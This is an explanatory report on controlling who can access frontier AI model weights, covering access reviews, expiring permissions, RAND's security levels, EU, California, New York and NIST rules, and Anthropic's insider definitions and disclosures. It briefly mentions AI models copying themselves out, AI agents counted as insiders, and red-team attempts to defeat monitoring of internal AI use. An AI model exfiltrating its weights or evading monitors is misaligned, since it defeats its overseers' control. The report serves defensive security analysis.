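With 50 new leftovers a quarter, as in the group of 3,000 people, the total climbs for years towards 1,000 if q is 5%, but settles at 100 if q is 50%. Holding reviews twice as often halves L if q stays the same, but it doesn't help if reviewers, with twice as many decisions to make, catch half the share of leftovers each time. Baumer and colleagues report that some organisations hold quarterly reviews when a yearly one would do, in case too few people take part, and that some may not finish one review before the next begins.

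A company can measure q by listing made-up permissions in a review and counting how many the reviewers remove, much as it can test approvers with bogus requests.

### Reviews by date, by job change and by disuse

A company can review permissions on a schedule or after an event such as a reorganisation, a job change or a security incident, according to the analyst firm KuppingerCole. It can also remove permissions automatically when nobody has used them for some time. The table shows the month in which each method would remove Dan's leftover permissions if it worked perfectly. Quarterly reviews happen at the end of months 3, 6, 9 and so on.

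| Leftover | Leftover since | Quarterly review | Review at each job change | Removal after three months without use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights, copied from a colleague | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 13 | Month 3 |
| Unreleased weights, through the guest group | Month 8 | Month 9 | Month 13 | Month 10 |
| Folder of converted weights | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 13 | Never, because a script of Dan's still reads it every night |
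| Starting jobs in any namespace | Month 17 | Month 18 | Month 21 | Month 19 |
| Interpretability role | Month 21 | Month 21 | Month 21 | Month 23 |

Without any of these methods, Dan's leftover permissions add up to 66 months of unnecessary access over the two years, counting each permission separately. Quarterly reviews cut this to 9 months, job-change reviews to 22 and automatic removal to 25.

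Quarterly reviews rank best in the table only because it assumes that reviewers catch everything. If each review had a 5% chance of removing the permission Dan copied on his first day, the permission would have a 66% chance of surviving all eight reviews. The real chance of survival would be higher, since a reviewer who has approved a permission once will probably approve it again.

A review at a job change covers only one person's permissions, and the old and new managers both know what has changed. However, it misses projects that end while the person stays on the same team. Automatic removal of unused permissions doesn't rely on anyone's attention, but it treats use as proof of need. Dan's forgotten script therefore keeps the folder open to him indefinitely, and an intruder who read the weights from his account every month would also prevent the permission from being removed.

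Combining job-change reviews with automatic removal would leave Dan with 10 months of unnecessary access, nearly as few as perfect quarterly reviews would. This combination is probably the best use of an AI developer's effort, with careful scheduled reviews only for the few people and programs that can reach raw weights.

Automatic removal will sometimes take away a permission somebody needs. Sinclair and Smith describe people sharing passwords, or moving data into outside spreadsheets, when access rules got in the way of their work. A company can remove permissions more aggressively if its request service can restore them within minutes.

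No AI developer appears to have published the share of its staff's permissions that are used. The specialists' 22.8% doesn't measure that share, because a permission can be excessive and still be used every day, as with Dan's folder.

### Whether automatic expiry makes reviews unnecessary

If all of Dan's permissions had expired after a few hours or days, none of the leftover permissions in the table would have lasted. That is a good reason to make permissions expire, and it might seem to make access reviews pointless.

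But under just-in-time access Dan is on a list of people who may request the weights, and that list grows the way the permissions did. His manager can copy a colleague's eligibility to him, and his eligibility as a guest of the pretrainers can outlast the project. Suppose ten people need the unreleased weights at any time, and five of them move to other work each year and are replaced. If nobody removes the old names, 25 people are eligible after three years. If each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the yearly chance that an intruder controls at least one eligible account rises from 10% to 22%.

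The access service automatically refuses requests from ineligible people, but Dan is still eligible, so it sends his request to Carla, the approver. She may remember approving his requests during the project and not know that he has left it.

Other permissions in the system don't expire unless somebody arranges it. If Carla changes teams, she may still be able to approve requests. Administrators and programs with renewable credentials may also keep permanent access. Exceptions are the most likely to remain, since people usually request them when the normal process doesn't suit them.

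Access that expires is much easier to review. The owner of the unreleased weights would have 25 names to check, few enough to ask each person. The service's log also shows when each of them last requested access and why, which is better evidence than a storage log full of automatic reads.

The company can make eligibility expire too, for example at every job change or after six months without a request. Dan would have lost his place on the list when he left the evaluation team in month 13. Someone who needs the weights only once a year would have to get the owner's approval to rejoin the list each time.

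## What standards and laws ask for

The companies in the examples so far have decided for themselves how many people may read the weights and how often to review the list. Outside bodies now address both questions. The most specific advice is in RAND's 2024 report, which is not legally binding. The rules that are binding leave most of the detail to the developer.

### RAND's five security levels

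RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop:

1. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
2. SL2 stops most professional hackers who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort.
3. SL3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
4. SL4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups.
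5. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND based the levels on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts. It describes them as benchmarks, not a standard that a company can be certified against. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows which access measures each level adds.

| Level | Number of people | Approval | Interfaces to the weights | Insiders |
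|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The groups of employees who need access, through a few broad roles | None specified | None specified, but the system logs access | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | None specified, but staff must use a hardware security key | Only from the internal network, with the weights kept on servers | Outside the threats this level covers |
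| SL3 | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access | Two people for changes to sensitive code, several for each full copy of the weights, and a security review of every sensitive action | Only ones that make copying difficult | Background checks, and further screening every six months |
| SL4 | No new limit | At least a day between proposing and approving a change to the interface's code | Special hardware that accepts only simple requests | Vetting like that for staff who handle nuclear weapons |
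| SL5 | No new limit | Several people for anything that leaves the isolated network | An isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights | Nobody works with the system alone |

SL3 sets separate limits for three kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on a server that holds the weights and caps output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Up to 20 may make copies, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must also approve each full copy. RAND doesn't say whether the three groups may overlap. If the groups don't overlap, 170 people could have some form of access.

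RAND doesn't explain how it chose these numbers. At the 1% yearly risk per account used earlier, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 63% for 100 people, 39% for 50 and 18% for 20. But the largest group is the least dangerous, because the output cap lets a thief take very little from a stolen account. So it makes sense to give more people access where each can take less.

The rule on interfaces is probably harder to meet than the ceilings. At SL3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly except on an isolated network. Ana's four-hour grant to open two checkpoints from her laptop would break this rule, even if Carla had checked the request carefully. RAND's rule against persistent access is milder, because it would allow permissions that people have to renew periodically, which could mean once a quarter.

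The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND says that better interfaces ease the conflict.

There was even less agreement about the top two levels. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. These levels are also hard to meet while running a business. At SL4, RAND suggests that hardware should limit all outgoing data to about 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 100 gigabytes a year for a two-terabyte model. The chat service imagined by Brown and colleagues, which sends out three terabytes of text a day, would use up that yearly allowance in 48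 minutes if the limit covered the whole service. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

At SL5, security comes before keeping the service running. Ben, the on-call engineer in the earlier example, could not bypass the rules to repair a failed server, and if the company lost a decryption key, it would permanently lose the data.

### Proposals for the highest level

RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the 2024 report, proposes a national effort to get there. RAND has since extended its security levels to the research ideas behind models.

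The most detailed attempt is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Their task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and aims to have this option ready by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand people, years to work and a budget of up to a billion dollars.

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to what they can access. Vetting ranges from basic checks at the lowest level to interviews with the person and their referees at the top two. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they must follow a two-person rule. Two people must authorise critical operations on the most valuable models.

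This approach relies somewhat less on keeping the access list short and somewhat more on the reliability of the people on it. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for a government security clearance, but list as an open question whether it is good enough without government help.

The draft could also make it harder to train one model across several sites. Each enclave that holds weights must be in a single building, and any transfer too large for the enclave's output limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A company might have to carry training updates between sites by hand, or might not be able to train across sites at all.

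### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to do so. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could influence norms elsewhere.

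Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories to the code must say which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to a million euros. This roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. The code also counts accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out as insider threats.

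An appendix lists the measures. The ones that bear most directly on access to weights are:

- **Authorised persons:** "explicitly authorising only required software and persons for access to model parameters", with multi-factor authentication and a check at least every six months
- **Devices:** an internal registry of every device and location that stores weights, and alerts if somebody copies them to an unmanaged device
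- **Interfaces:** a security review of any software interface that can reach the weights, and protections such as limits on output
- **Numbers:** "limiting the number of people who have non-hardened interface-access to model parameters"
- **Insiders:** background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights or might reasonably obtain it, and on those with access to the systems that control it

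These measures cover several of the indirect routes described in earlier sections. Software needs explicit authorisation, just as people do, so a converter that can read every model should be on the list. The background checks apply to administrators who can't read the weights but could give themselves permission to.

The wording on numbers is much weaker than RAND's because it doesn't set a maximum number of people. "Non-hardened" presumably means access without protections such as an output limit. If so, a company could comply by moving most of its researchers to a server with capped output, which RAND also recommends. The listed measures don't include second-person approval or access that expires.

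The six-month interval is also fairly long. With a perfect review every six months, Dan would have had 18 months of unnecessary access over his two years, twice as many as with quarterly reviews.

The measures protect "unreleased model parameters". This term seems to include the private weights of models that the public can already use through a website, because signatories have to keep the protections until they publish the weights for download or securely delete them.

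A larger gap is that the code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are publicly available, on the reasoning that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free download. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, every less capable private model fell outside the commitment. A developer may still want to protect such a model for commercial reasons, but the code doesn't require it.

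But the code also requires companies to give evaluation teams, including independent outside ones, adequate access to the model, which may include its activations and gradients (the error signals used in training). Interpretability researchers need much the same material, and enough of it can reveal the weights, as the earlier matrix example showed. The code leaves companies to find security measures suited to this risk.

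#### How the EU can check

A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes all the company's security measures and how closely they match guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office normally receives it by the time the model goes on the market, when the weights may already have existed for months. The published summary can leave out details that would help an attacker.

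Signatories must also tell the AI Office within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore ask a company how many people can read its weights, but the Code of Practice gives no number to compare the answer with.

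### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

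SB 53 doesn't limit who may have access, require a second person's approval or set an interval for reviews. A company could meet this part of the law with a vague description, and has a reason to, because the attorney general could enforce a precise promise such as "no more than thirty people". The law may therefore discourage the detail most useful to outsiders.

Developers also have to report certain incidents to the state within fifteen days. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, is on the list only if it results in death or injury, so a theft that hurt nobody would not be reportable under that heading.

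New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to follow California's approach, takes effect in January 2027. It also relies on a published framework and sets no cap on access, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its new oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which gained some experience in examining how many people have access when it investigated the Twitter takeover.

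### NIST's overlays

An overlay adapts the general controls in NIST's catalogue, such as the least-privilege control AC-6, to a particular kind of system. NIST plans five overlays for AI, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. They treat model weights as one of the components that need protection.

The work has been slow. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reported that NIST expected to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST released an outline for discussion instead. The project has published no overlay for developers, the one that would matter most for frontier weights.

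NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the "moderate" baseline, the middle of NIST's three standard sets of controls. That baseline includes AC-6 and periodic reviews of privileges. NIST's catalogue also has a control for dual authorisation (second-person approval), but none of the three baselines includes it. Unless the developer overlay adds that control, a company could follow all of NIST's advice and still let one person open the weights alone.

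### Counts, processes and disclosure

| Source | Who is bound | What it asks on access | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 | Nobody | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, no persistent access, restricted interfaces | Companies compare themselves with it |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Nobody | Five levels of vetting, two people for critical operations | No formal check yet |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Companies that sign | Named people and software, checks every six months, a limited but unspecified number of people | Reports to the AI Office, which can demand more |
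| SB 53 | Large frontier developers, under California law | A published account of how they protect unreleased weights | The attorney general can act if a company breaks its own framework |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, under New York law, from 2027 | A published framework | A state oversight office |
| NIST | Federal agencies for the general controls, and companies only by choice | Least privilege and regular reviews | Agencies' own assessments |

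Only RAND specifies how many people should have access. The EU code and NIST's controls mostly prescribe a process, although the code also calls for companies to keep the number of people low. The two state laws require disclosure.

The company with 100 staff has 48 names on its access list for the unreleased model, just under RAND's ceiling of 50 for people who work with weights directly. It would still fail SL3 because those 48 people aren't on an isolated network. The true count of people with access, including indirect routes, was 86.

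Under the EU code, the company would have to show that each of the 48 needs access. The evaluators' ability to start jobs that read the weights would be a clear failing, since nobody had authorised it. In California, the company would have to describe its protections and keep to the description. If its revenue were below $500 million, it wouldn't have to publish a framework.

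## Who counts as having access, and what developers have disclosed

A company has to decide whom to count before it can apply RAND's ceilings of 100, 50 and 20 people. Two developers with identical systems could honestly report very different numbers, because the industry has no agreed definition of who "has access to the weights."

### Drawing the line

Suppose the 100-person company from the earlier examples has finished training its unreleased model and tightened its rules. Evaluators can no longer start jobs next to the model, nobody has standing access to the files, and an approver must agree to every request from the 48 people who used to read them freely.

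Under any definition, an engineer who can open the checkpoint folder whenever she likes has access to the weights, and an evaluator who can only send prompts does not.

Ana, who can request access, is harder to classify. She can't open anything now. If the access service approved her requests automatically, she could get the weights whenever she wanted, and it would make little sense to leave her off the list. But Carla has to agree, so Ana can't get the weights by herself.

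An engineer who maintains the model's test server isn't allowed to open the weight files, but he can copy them without asking anyone because he can run his own programs on the same machine. He would no longer count as having access if the server ran only code that a second person had reviewed.

An administrator who can change permissions belongs on the list if the system lets her give herself access alone.

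Confidential computing, where it works, would prevent a cloud company's technicians from accessing a developer's model weights. Otherwise, their access depends on the cloud company's internal rules, which the developer doesn't set and may not know in detail.

The chief executive probably has no account on the cluster, but she could tell an administrator to give her a copy of the weights, and he might fear for his job if he refused. Requiring a second person's approval helps less here than elsewhere, because she could order two employees to comply almost as easily as one.

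These cases suggest defining a holder as anyone who could get a usable copy of the weights, using access they have or can give themselves, without the agreement of another person who is free to refuse. The engineer, the administrator and the technician are holders unless the company or its cloud provider has blocked their routes to the weights. The executive is a holder if her staff can't safely refuse her. Ana is a requester, and the company should count requesters separately because one careless approval turns a requester into a holder.

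A researcher who left the project but kept a converted checkpoint on another disk is also a holder, although no permissions list would show it. AI agents fit the definition badly because they aren't people, and their number can change by the hour. Anthropic already counts them as insiders for some purposes. It plans to search its records for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

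### One company, six headcounts

The table shows how the count for the unreleased model grows as the company includes more kinds of people. The numbers are invented, and nobody appears in two rows.

| Who | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Can open the files now without asking | 0 | 0 |
| Can request access, which an approver must grant | 48 | 48 |
| Can run their own code on a machine that holds the weights | 6 | 54 |
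| Can change who has permission | 8 | 62 |
| Work for the cloud company and can get into those machines | 25 | 87 |
| Could order an administrator to hand over a copy | 3 | 90 |

The company could truthfully say that nobody has standing access to the weights, or that 48, 62 or 90 people have access. Under the definition above, the number is 42, which is everyone in the table except the requesters.

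None of those 42 people is on the list of who may ask for the files, which is the list the company would naturally consult. Shortening that list from 48 to 20 wouldn't change the number of holders, but requiring a second person to approve permission changes would remove eight holders at once.

### Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic has a written definition of who counts as having access. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, for some years included the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. These protections were meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights of Anthropic's more dangerous models, and the policy listed the attackers they did not have to stop.

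Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, reduced the range of insiders that the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect against. A footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, according to Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026), where the change is listed as minor. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the standard the same month.

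The old wording covered people who were both skilled and controlled by a foreign state, while the new wording covers people who meet either condition. Anthropic also gives "sophisticated" an unusual meaning. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to the systems that process weights or who can request temporary access to those systems.

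So sophistication here means access, not skill. A new researcher who barely knows how to use the cluster qualifies from the day she can request time on it, while a gifted hacker in the sales department does not. In the example company, the old wording required the standard to address the threat of a pretrainer stealing the weights for money, unless a state was behind her, but the new wording does not.

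The exclusion seems to cover only what such people choose to do, not what others do with their accounts. Anthropic still aims to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, and it lists the takeover of employees' devices among the attacks it plans for. If a criminal gang hijacked Ana's laptop and used it to steal model weights, Anthropic would presumably regard the gang as the attacker and the theft as one its protections should prevent.

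Anthropic's stated reason is that defending against these insiders and the most capable states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A company that has to let some people work with weights can't easily prevent all of them from doing harm, and admitting this is better than claiming a protection that doesn't exist. But the excluded insiders also have the best opportunity to steal the weights. Readers who took "sophisticated" in its ordinary sense would have imagined a few spies.

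The February report isn't quite consistent, either. One appendix excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to systems that process weights. If sophisticated insiders already include everyone with persistent access, the second half of that phrase is redundant. Perhaps the phrase uses "sophisticated" in its everyday sense. On that reading, the protections would still have to stop an ordinary researcher who can only request access. At the example company, this would decide the status of 48 people.

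### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose engineers and technicians maintain many of the servers that hold the weights.

While version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force, a critic argued in an online discussion that its definition of sophisticated insiders covered far more people than it seemed to. The critic estimated that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive to get at Anthropic's weights. In the critic's view, some of them plainly worked outside Anthropic and had interests opposed to its own, yet the policy would label them sophisticated insiders and exclude them from the attackers it aimed to protect against.

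An Anthropic employee replied that they doubted thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access to weights. The critic agreed that almost nobody at the partners did, but argued that the definition concerns systems that process weights, so the relevant number is how many people can physically or digitally get into those machines.

The definition's wording supports the critic, because it refers to systems rather than files and doesn't mention authorisation. A technician who can log in to an inference server has access to a system that processes weights, even if his employer forbids him to look at the weights.

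The word "insider" gives the employee's side a better argument. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers the standard had to stop, which suggests that an insider meant someone on Anthropic's own staff. The cloud company's technician would then be an outsider, and the standard would have had to stop him if he tried to steal weights for a criminal group.

That reading closes the gap in the policy's scope but makes its claim much bolder. Anthropic would be promising protection against people it doesn't employ or vet, working on machines it doesn't own, and would be relying on each cloud company's controls to provide it. On the critic's reading, hundreds of people fall outside the policy. An explicit sentence about partners' staff would have made clear which reading Anthropic meant.

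The estimate of hundreds is a guess, because it depends on what the cloud companies let their engineers do. Some may have no engineer who can read a customer's memory without an approval that leaves a record, and others may have many. The critic also allowed that someone authorised to handle weights in some ways could still commit a breach by handling them in another, such as without extensive logging. A count of who can reach the machines would not separate authorised from unauthorised ways of handling the weights.

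The problem of who has access is likely to grow. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report says the weights become harder to protect as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security maturity varies. Each new provider has its own engineers and technicians, and its own rules about what they can see.

### The policy now in force

Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 no longer defines future protections as lists of required controls, which the company had found too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers that argument must address.

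Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The table of dangers and planned protections near its start doesn't mention sophisticated insiders. In the table, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, says the specifics may change, and refers readers to its Risk Reports for updates. Those reports now contain the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Anthropic placed them out of scope in February and, according to rud.is, again in August, when it added that no frontier AI developer currently meets the standard of stopping both these insiders and the best-equipped states.

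The same policy also describes what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should eventually do, and it sets a very different boundary there. Once AI systems can replace a company's research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" couldn't use that access to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on employees and contractors up to and including the chief executive. These controls would cover the executive in the table above, but they are mainly meant to stop people from evading the company's rules on how they use its models, which is a broader concern than copying files.

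It also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 at that point. Full SL4 would include SL3's numerical ceilings. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations while competitors don't.

Anthropic disclosed in August that it has a model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is used only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) considers Model 2's weights especially damaging to lose, and objects that Anthropic still protects them to the ASL-3 level and treats national governments and its own sophisticated insiders as outside the scope of its protections.

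### The ten controls

The February report lists ten "notable" controls that protect weights. The last column is an assessment of whether each would hinder a dishonest requester whose own login, laptop and location all meet the access requirements.

| Control | How it works | Does it hinder a dishonest requester? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | The network restricts how fast data leaves sensitive environments | Yes |
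| Second-person approval | A second employee must approve access to weights and some other resources | Yes, if the approver is careful |
| Approved software only | Employees' devices run only programs the company has approved | Barely, because approved tools can also copy files |
| Hardware security keys | Staff log in with a physical key that won't work on a fake site | No |
| Approved devices | Only company-managed devices can log in to systems with weights | A little, since she has to use a managed laptop |
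| Storage restrictions | Cloud rules stop anyone from writing weights outside the company's own storage | Yes |
| Hourly re-authentication | Privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour | No |
| Separated networks | Barriers between environments of different sensitivity | No, because she may enter the right one |
| Central monitoring | Software searches combined logs for unusual patterns | Perhaps, if her copying looks unusual |
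| Approved locations | Systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks | A little |

Only three of the ten would clearly hinder her. The others mostly stop strangers with stolen credentials or malware, which matches the attackers Anthropic says it aims to stop.

A privileged cloud identity is an account with powerful rights over the infrastructure that a company rents, such as the right to change permissions. Requiring its owner to re-authenticate every hour doesn't change who has access, because she can touch her security key and continue. It does limit how long a thief can use a stolen session. A session stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average. Copying Kimi K3's files over a ten-gigabit connection takes 21 minutes, so if nothing limited outgoing data, the thief would have enough time about 65% of the time. The hourly rule helps much more against a thief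 who finds the session in a log the next day.

The August report lists the same ten, according to rud.is, but Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them, compared with one redaction in February. Anthropic may have added qualifications, or it may have written down ones it already knew about.

In October 2024, before the standard took effect, Anthropic published plans for ASL-3 security that included several levels of staff clearance, security team review of every infrastructure change, and research tools that are easy to use but give no direct access to weights. None of these is among the ten controls in the 2026 lists, but the lists cover only notable measures, so Anthropic may well have built the tools without listing them. The tools affect the number of people with access more than most of the ten controls do, because a researcher who can work through them doesn't need to request access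 to weights.

The same plans mention decoys, including fake model weights. No one's job requires opening a decoy file, so an alarm set off by opening one is unlikely to be false. Decoys work against dishonest people with access as well as outsiders, provided those with access don't know which files are fake.

Publishing a list of controls also binds Anthropic a little, because under version 3.0 of its policy it must either follow the practices a Risk Report describes or track and report noteworthy departures. The same rule would apply to the number of holders if a future report included it.

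### What other developers have published

In 2024, OpenAI said it wanted technical barriers against its cloud provider's engineers and data-centre technicians, whose status Anthropic's wording left in doubt. This was an aim, however, and a company can more easily be broad in stating an aim than in listing the attackers it says it can already stop. OpenAI's description of AccessManager covers the procedure for granting access but not the number of people who go through it.

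Google has published unusually detailed accounts of how its engineers access live systems, but these cover the services behind its products, and the same rules may not apply to research clusters holding Gemini's weights. The Google DeepMind paper on safety recommends narrow interfaces to models but doesn't report how many staff still bypass them.

The clearest comparison between xAI and Meta is their response to the EU code of practice, whose security chapter xAI signed and Meta refused to sign. Outsiders can't learn from either decision how many people have access to their model weights.

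### Figures that resemble a headcount

Neither of Anthropic's lists of controls includes the number of people with raw weight access. A careless reader could mistake some other disclosed figures for that number.

The largest figure is about 50,000 people, who rated or wrote training examples for Anthropic through outside vendors. From May 2025 to April 2026, they could use its models without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, they produced around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,660 each. The incident was serious, but it added no holders under the definition above because these people only sent prompts and read answers.

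The critic's figure of hundreds is more relevant because it concerns weights, but it is one outsider's estimate of a group whose boundaries the two sides disputed. RAND's figures of 100, 50 and 20 are recommendations and don't describe any company.

Anthropic has published the proportion of its staff covered by another kind of control. In February it reported that, for more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude made for them.

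### What a published count would tell an attacker

A number doesn't name anyone, but it does tell an attacker which tactics are worth trying. Take a company with 3,000 employees and an attacker who tricks 20 of them, chosen at random, into giving up their accounts. The chance that at least one of the 20 is a holder is

1 − (1 − m/3000)²⁰,

where m is the number of holders. With 30 holders the chance is about 18%, and with 300 it is about 88%. So a count of 300 would tell the attacker that casual phishing is enough, and a count of 30 would tell them to find out who the holders are first.

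Attackers could learn most of what they need about who has access even if a company never published the number. Twitter's attackers used one stolen account to look around the internal network and work out who had the account tools. Job titles, research papers and conference talks also reveal much about who works on a model. Names, on-call times, approvers' identities and details of exceptions would be far more useful to a thief, and a company can keep all of those secret while publishing a rounded total.

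Anthropic already publishes information that would help a dishonest insider more than a rounded count of people with access would. Its August report gives the share of internal AI traffic that its monitors check, which ranges from 100% for one kind of traffic to 0.02% for another, according to rud.is. An insider could use those rates to choose the traffic least likely to be checked. Anthropic withheld the specific ways to defeat the monitoring, partly to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. By that standard, a rounded count looks safe to publish.

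The secrecy is also only partial. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with its "regular-clearance staff", so many employees, perhaps including a dishonest one, can read any caveat about a weakness in the protection of weights. Redaction still has some value because it keeps outsiders from reading about those weaknesses online.

### What it would let outsiders check

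Outsiders could compare the number of people with access to RAND's ceilings and check whether it grows as fast as the workforce. If a developer's staff doubled in a year and the number with access went from 40 to 45, that would be good evidence that the developer was controlling access. Outsiders could also ask why one developer needs to give access to ten times as many people as another with similar models.

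Disclosures about access need to define it, as the six headcounts showed. A useful disclosure would include at least three numbers and how the company arrived at them: the company's staff who hold access, the people who can request it, and the partners' staff who can get into the machines. For the example company, these would be 17, 48 and 25. If the cloud provider wouldn't share its figure, the company could say so, which would still be informative.

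Publishing the number of people with access also gives a company an incentive to make that number look smaller. The company could halve it by replacing standing access with access on request and having the system approve every request automatically, or by moving the server to an outside provider and no longer counting the people who run it. Settling who counts before publishing the first number would prevent the more obvious tricks. Companies have another reason to hesitate before publishing, because California's law can hold them to a precise promise.

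A company can also be wrong about its own systems. The missing biological filters went unnoticed for eleven months, partly because the setting that turned them off also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Similarly, a company that miscounts the people with access because its storage system doesn't log a certain access route would publish the wrong number in good faith.

An outside reviewer could address both secrecy and error. Under Anthropic's rules, a reviewer receives the Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions, must keep confidential details secret, and publishes a judgement on the company's reasoning and on whether the public redactions were reasonable. Anthropic requires this review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit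 Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has also been able to request a review. It hadn't done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, but the details of the weaknesses are not public.

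The same arrangement would work for model weights. A reviewer could take the company's list of holders, pick twenty employees who aren't on it, and try to open a checkpoint using only those employees' permissions. If any attempt succeeded, the list would be wrong, and the reviewer could publish that finding with a rounded count, without describing how the attempt worked.

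## What restricted access costs research

When a company gives fewer people standing access, some of its researchers work more slowly. Ana now has to request access she used to have, Carla has to stop work to check the request, and both depend on tools that other engineers had to build. AI developers acknowledge these burdens but have published very few figures on them.

### Where the time goes

The most visible effect of restricted access on research is delay. If Ana asks for access at ten o'clock and Carla is in a meeting until eleven, the experiment starts an hour late. Ana can do other work in the meantime, but the result still arrives later, and the delays add up when each experiment depends on the one before. Ten such experiments of two hours each take two and a half working days, or seven and a half if each needs an approval that takes four hours.

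Requesting access breaks people's concentration, which slows their work even when approval is quick. Ana has to write a justification, turn to something else and then remember what she was testing, so a two-minute approval might delay her by ten minutes.

Debugging is slower when the engineer can't look at the data. With a checkpoint open, she might check one possible fault every two minutes. Through an interface that only runs approved jobs, each check might take thirty minutes. If there are ten equally likely faults, she will need five or six checks on average to find the right one. That takes about eleven minutes with the files open and two and three quarter hours through the interface.

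Access limits also reduce collaboration by restricting who can help. If Ana has a puzzling chart from a model Dan isn't allowed to see, she has to describe the problem to him, and she may leave out the detail he would have noticed.

Finally, the access system itself takes work. Somebody has to define the roles, build the interfaces, check requests and carry out the access reviews.

### An estimate for 300 researchers

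Take a company with 300 researchers who each make three requests a week and lose 20 minutes on each one. The total is

300 × 3 × 20 minutes = 300 hours a week.

Together the researchers work 12,000 hours a week, so they lose 2.5% of their time, or the work of seven or eight full-time people. All these inputs are invented, and the result depends most on the twenty-minute figure.

Suppose a researcher loses ten minutes to broken concentration with each request, plus whatever part of the wait she can't fill with useful work. The table shows the share of her working time lost, still assuming three requests a week.

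| Wait for approval | She fills the whole wait | She fills three quarters of it | She fills none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 40 minutes | 1.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 hours | 1.3% | 8.8% | 31% |
| One working day | 1.3% | 16% | 61% |

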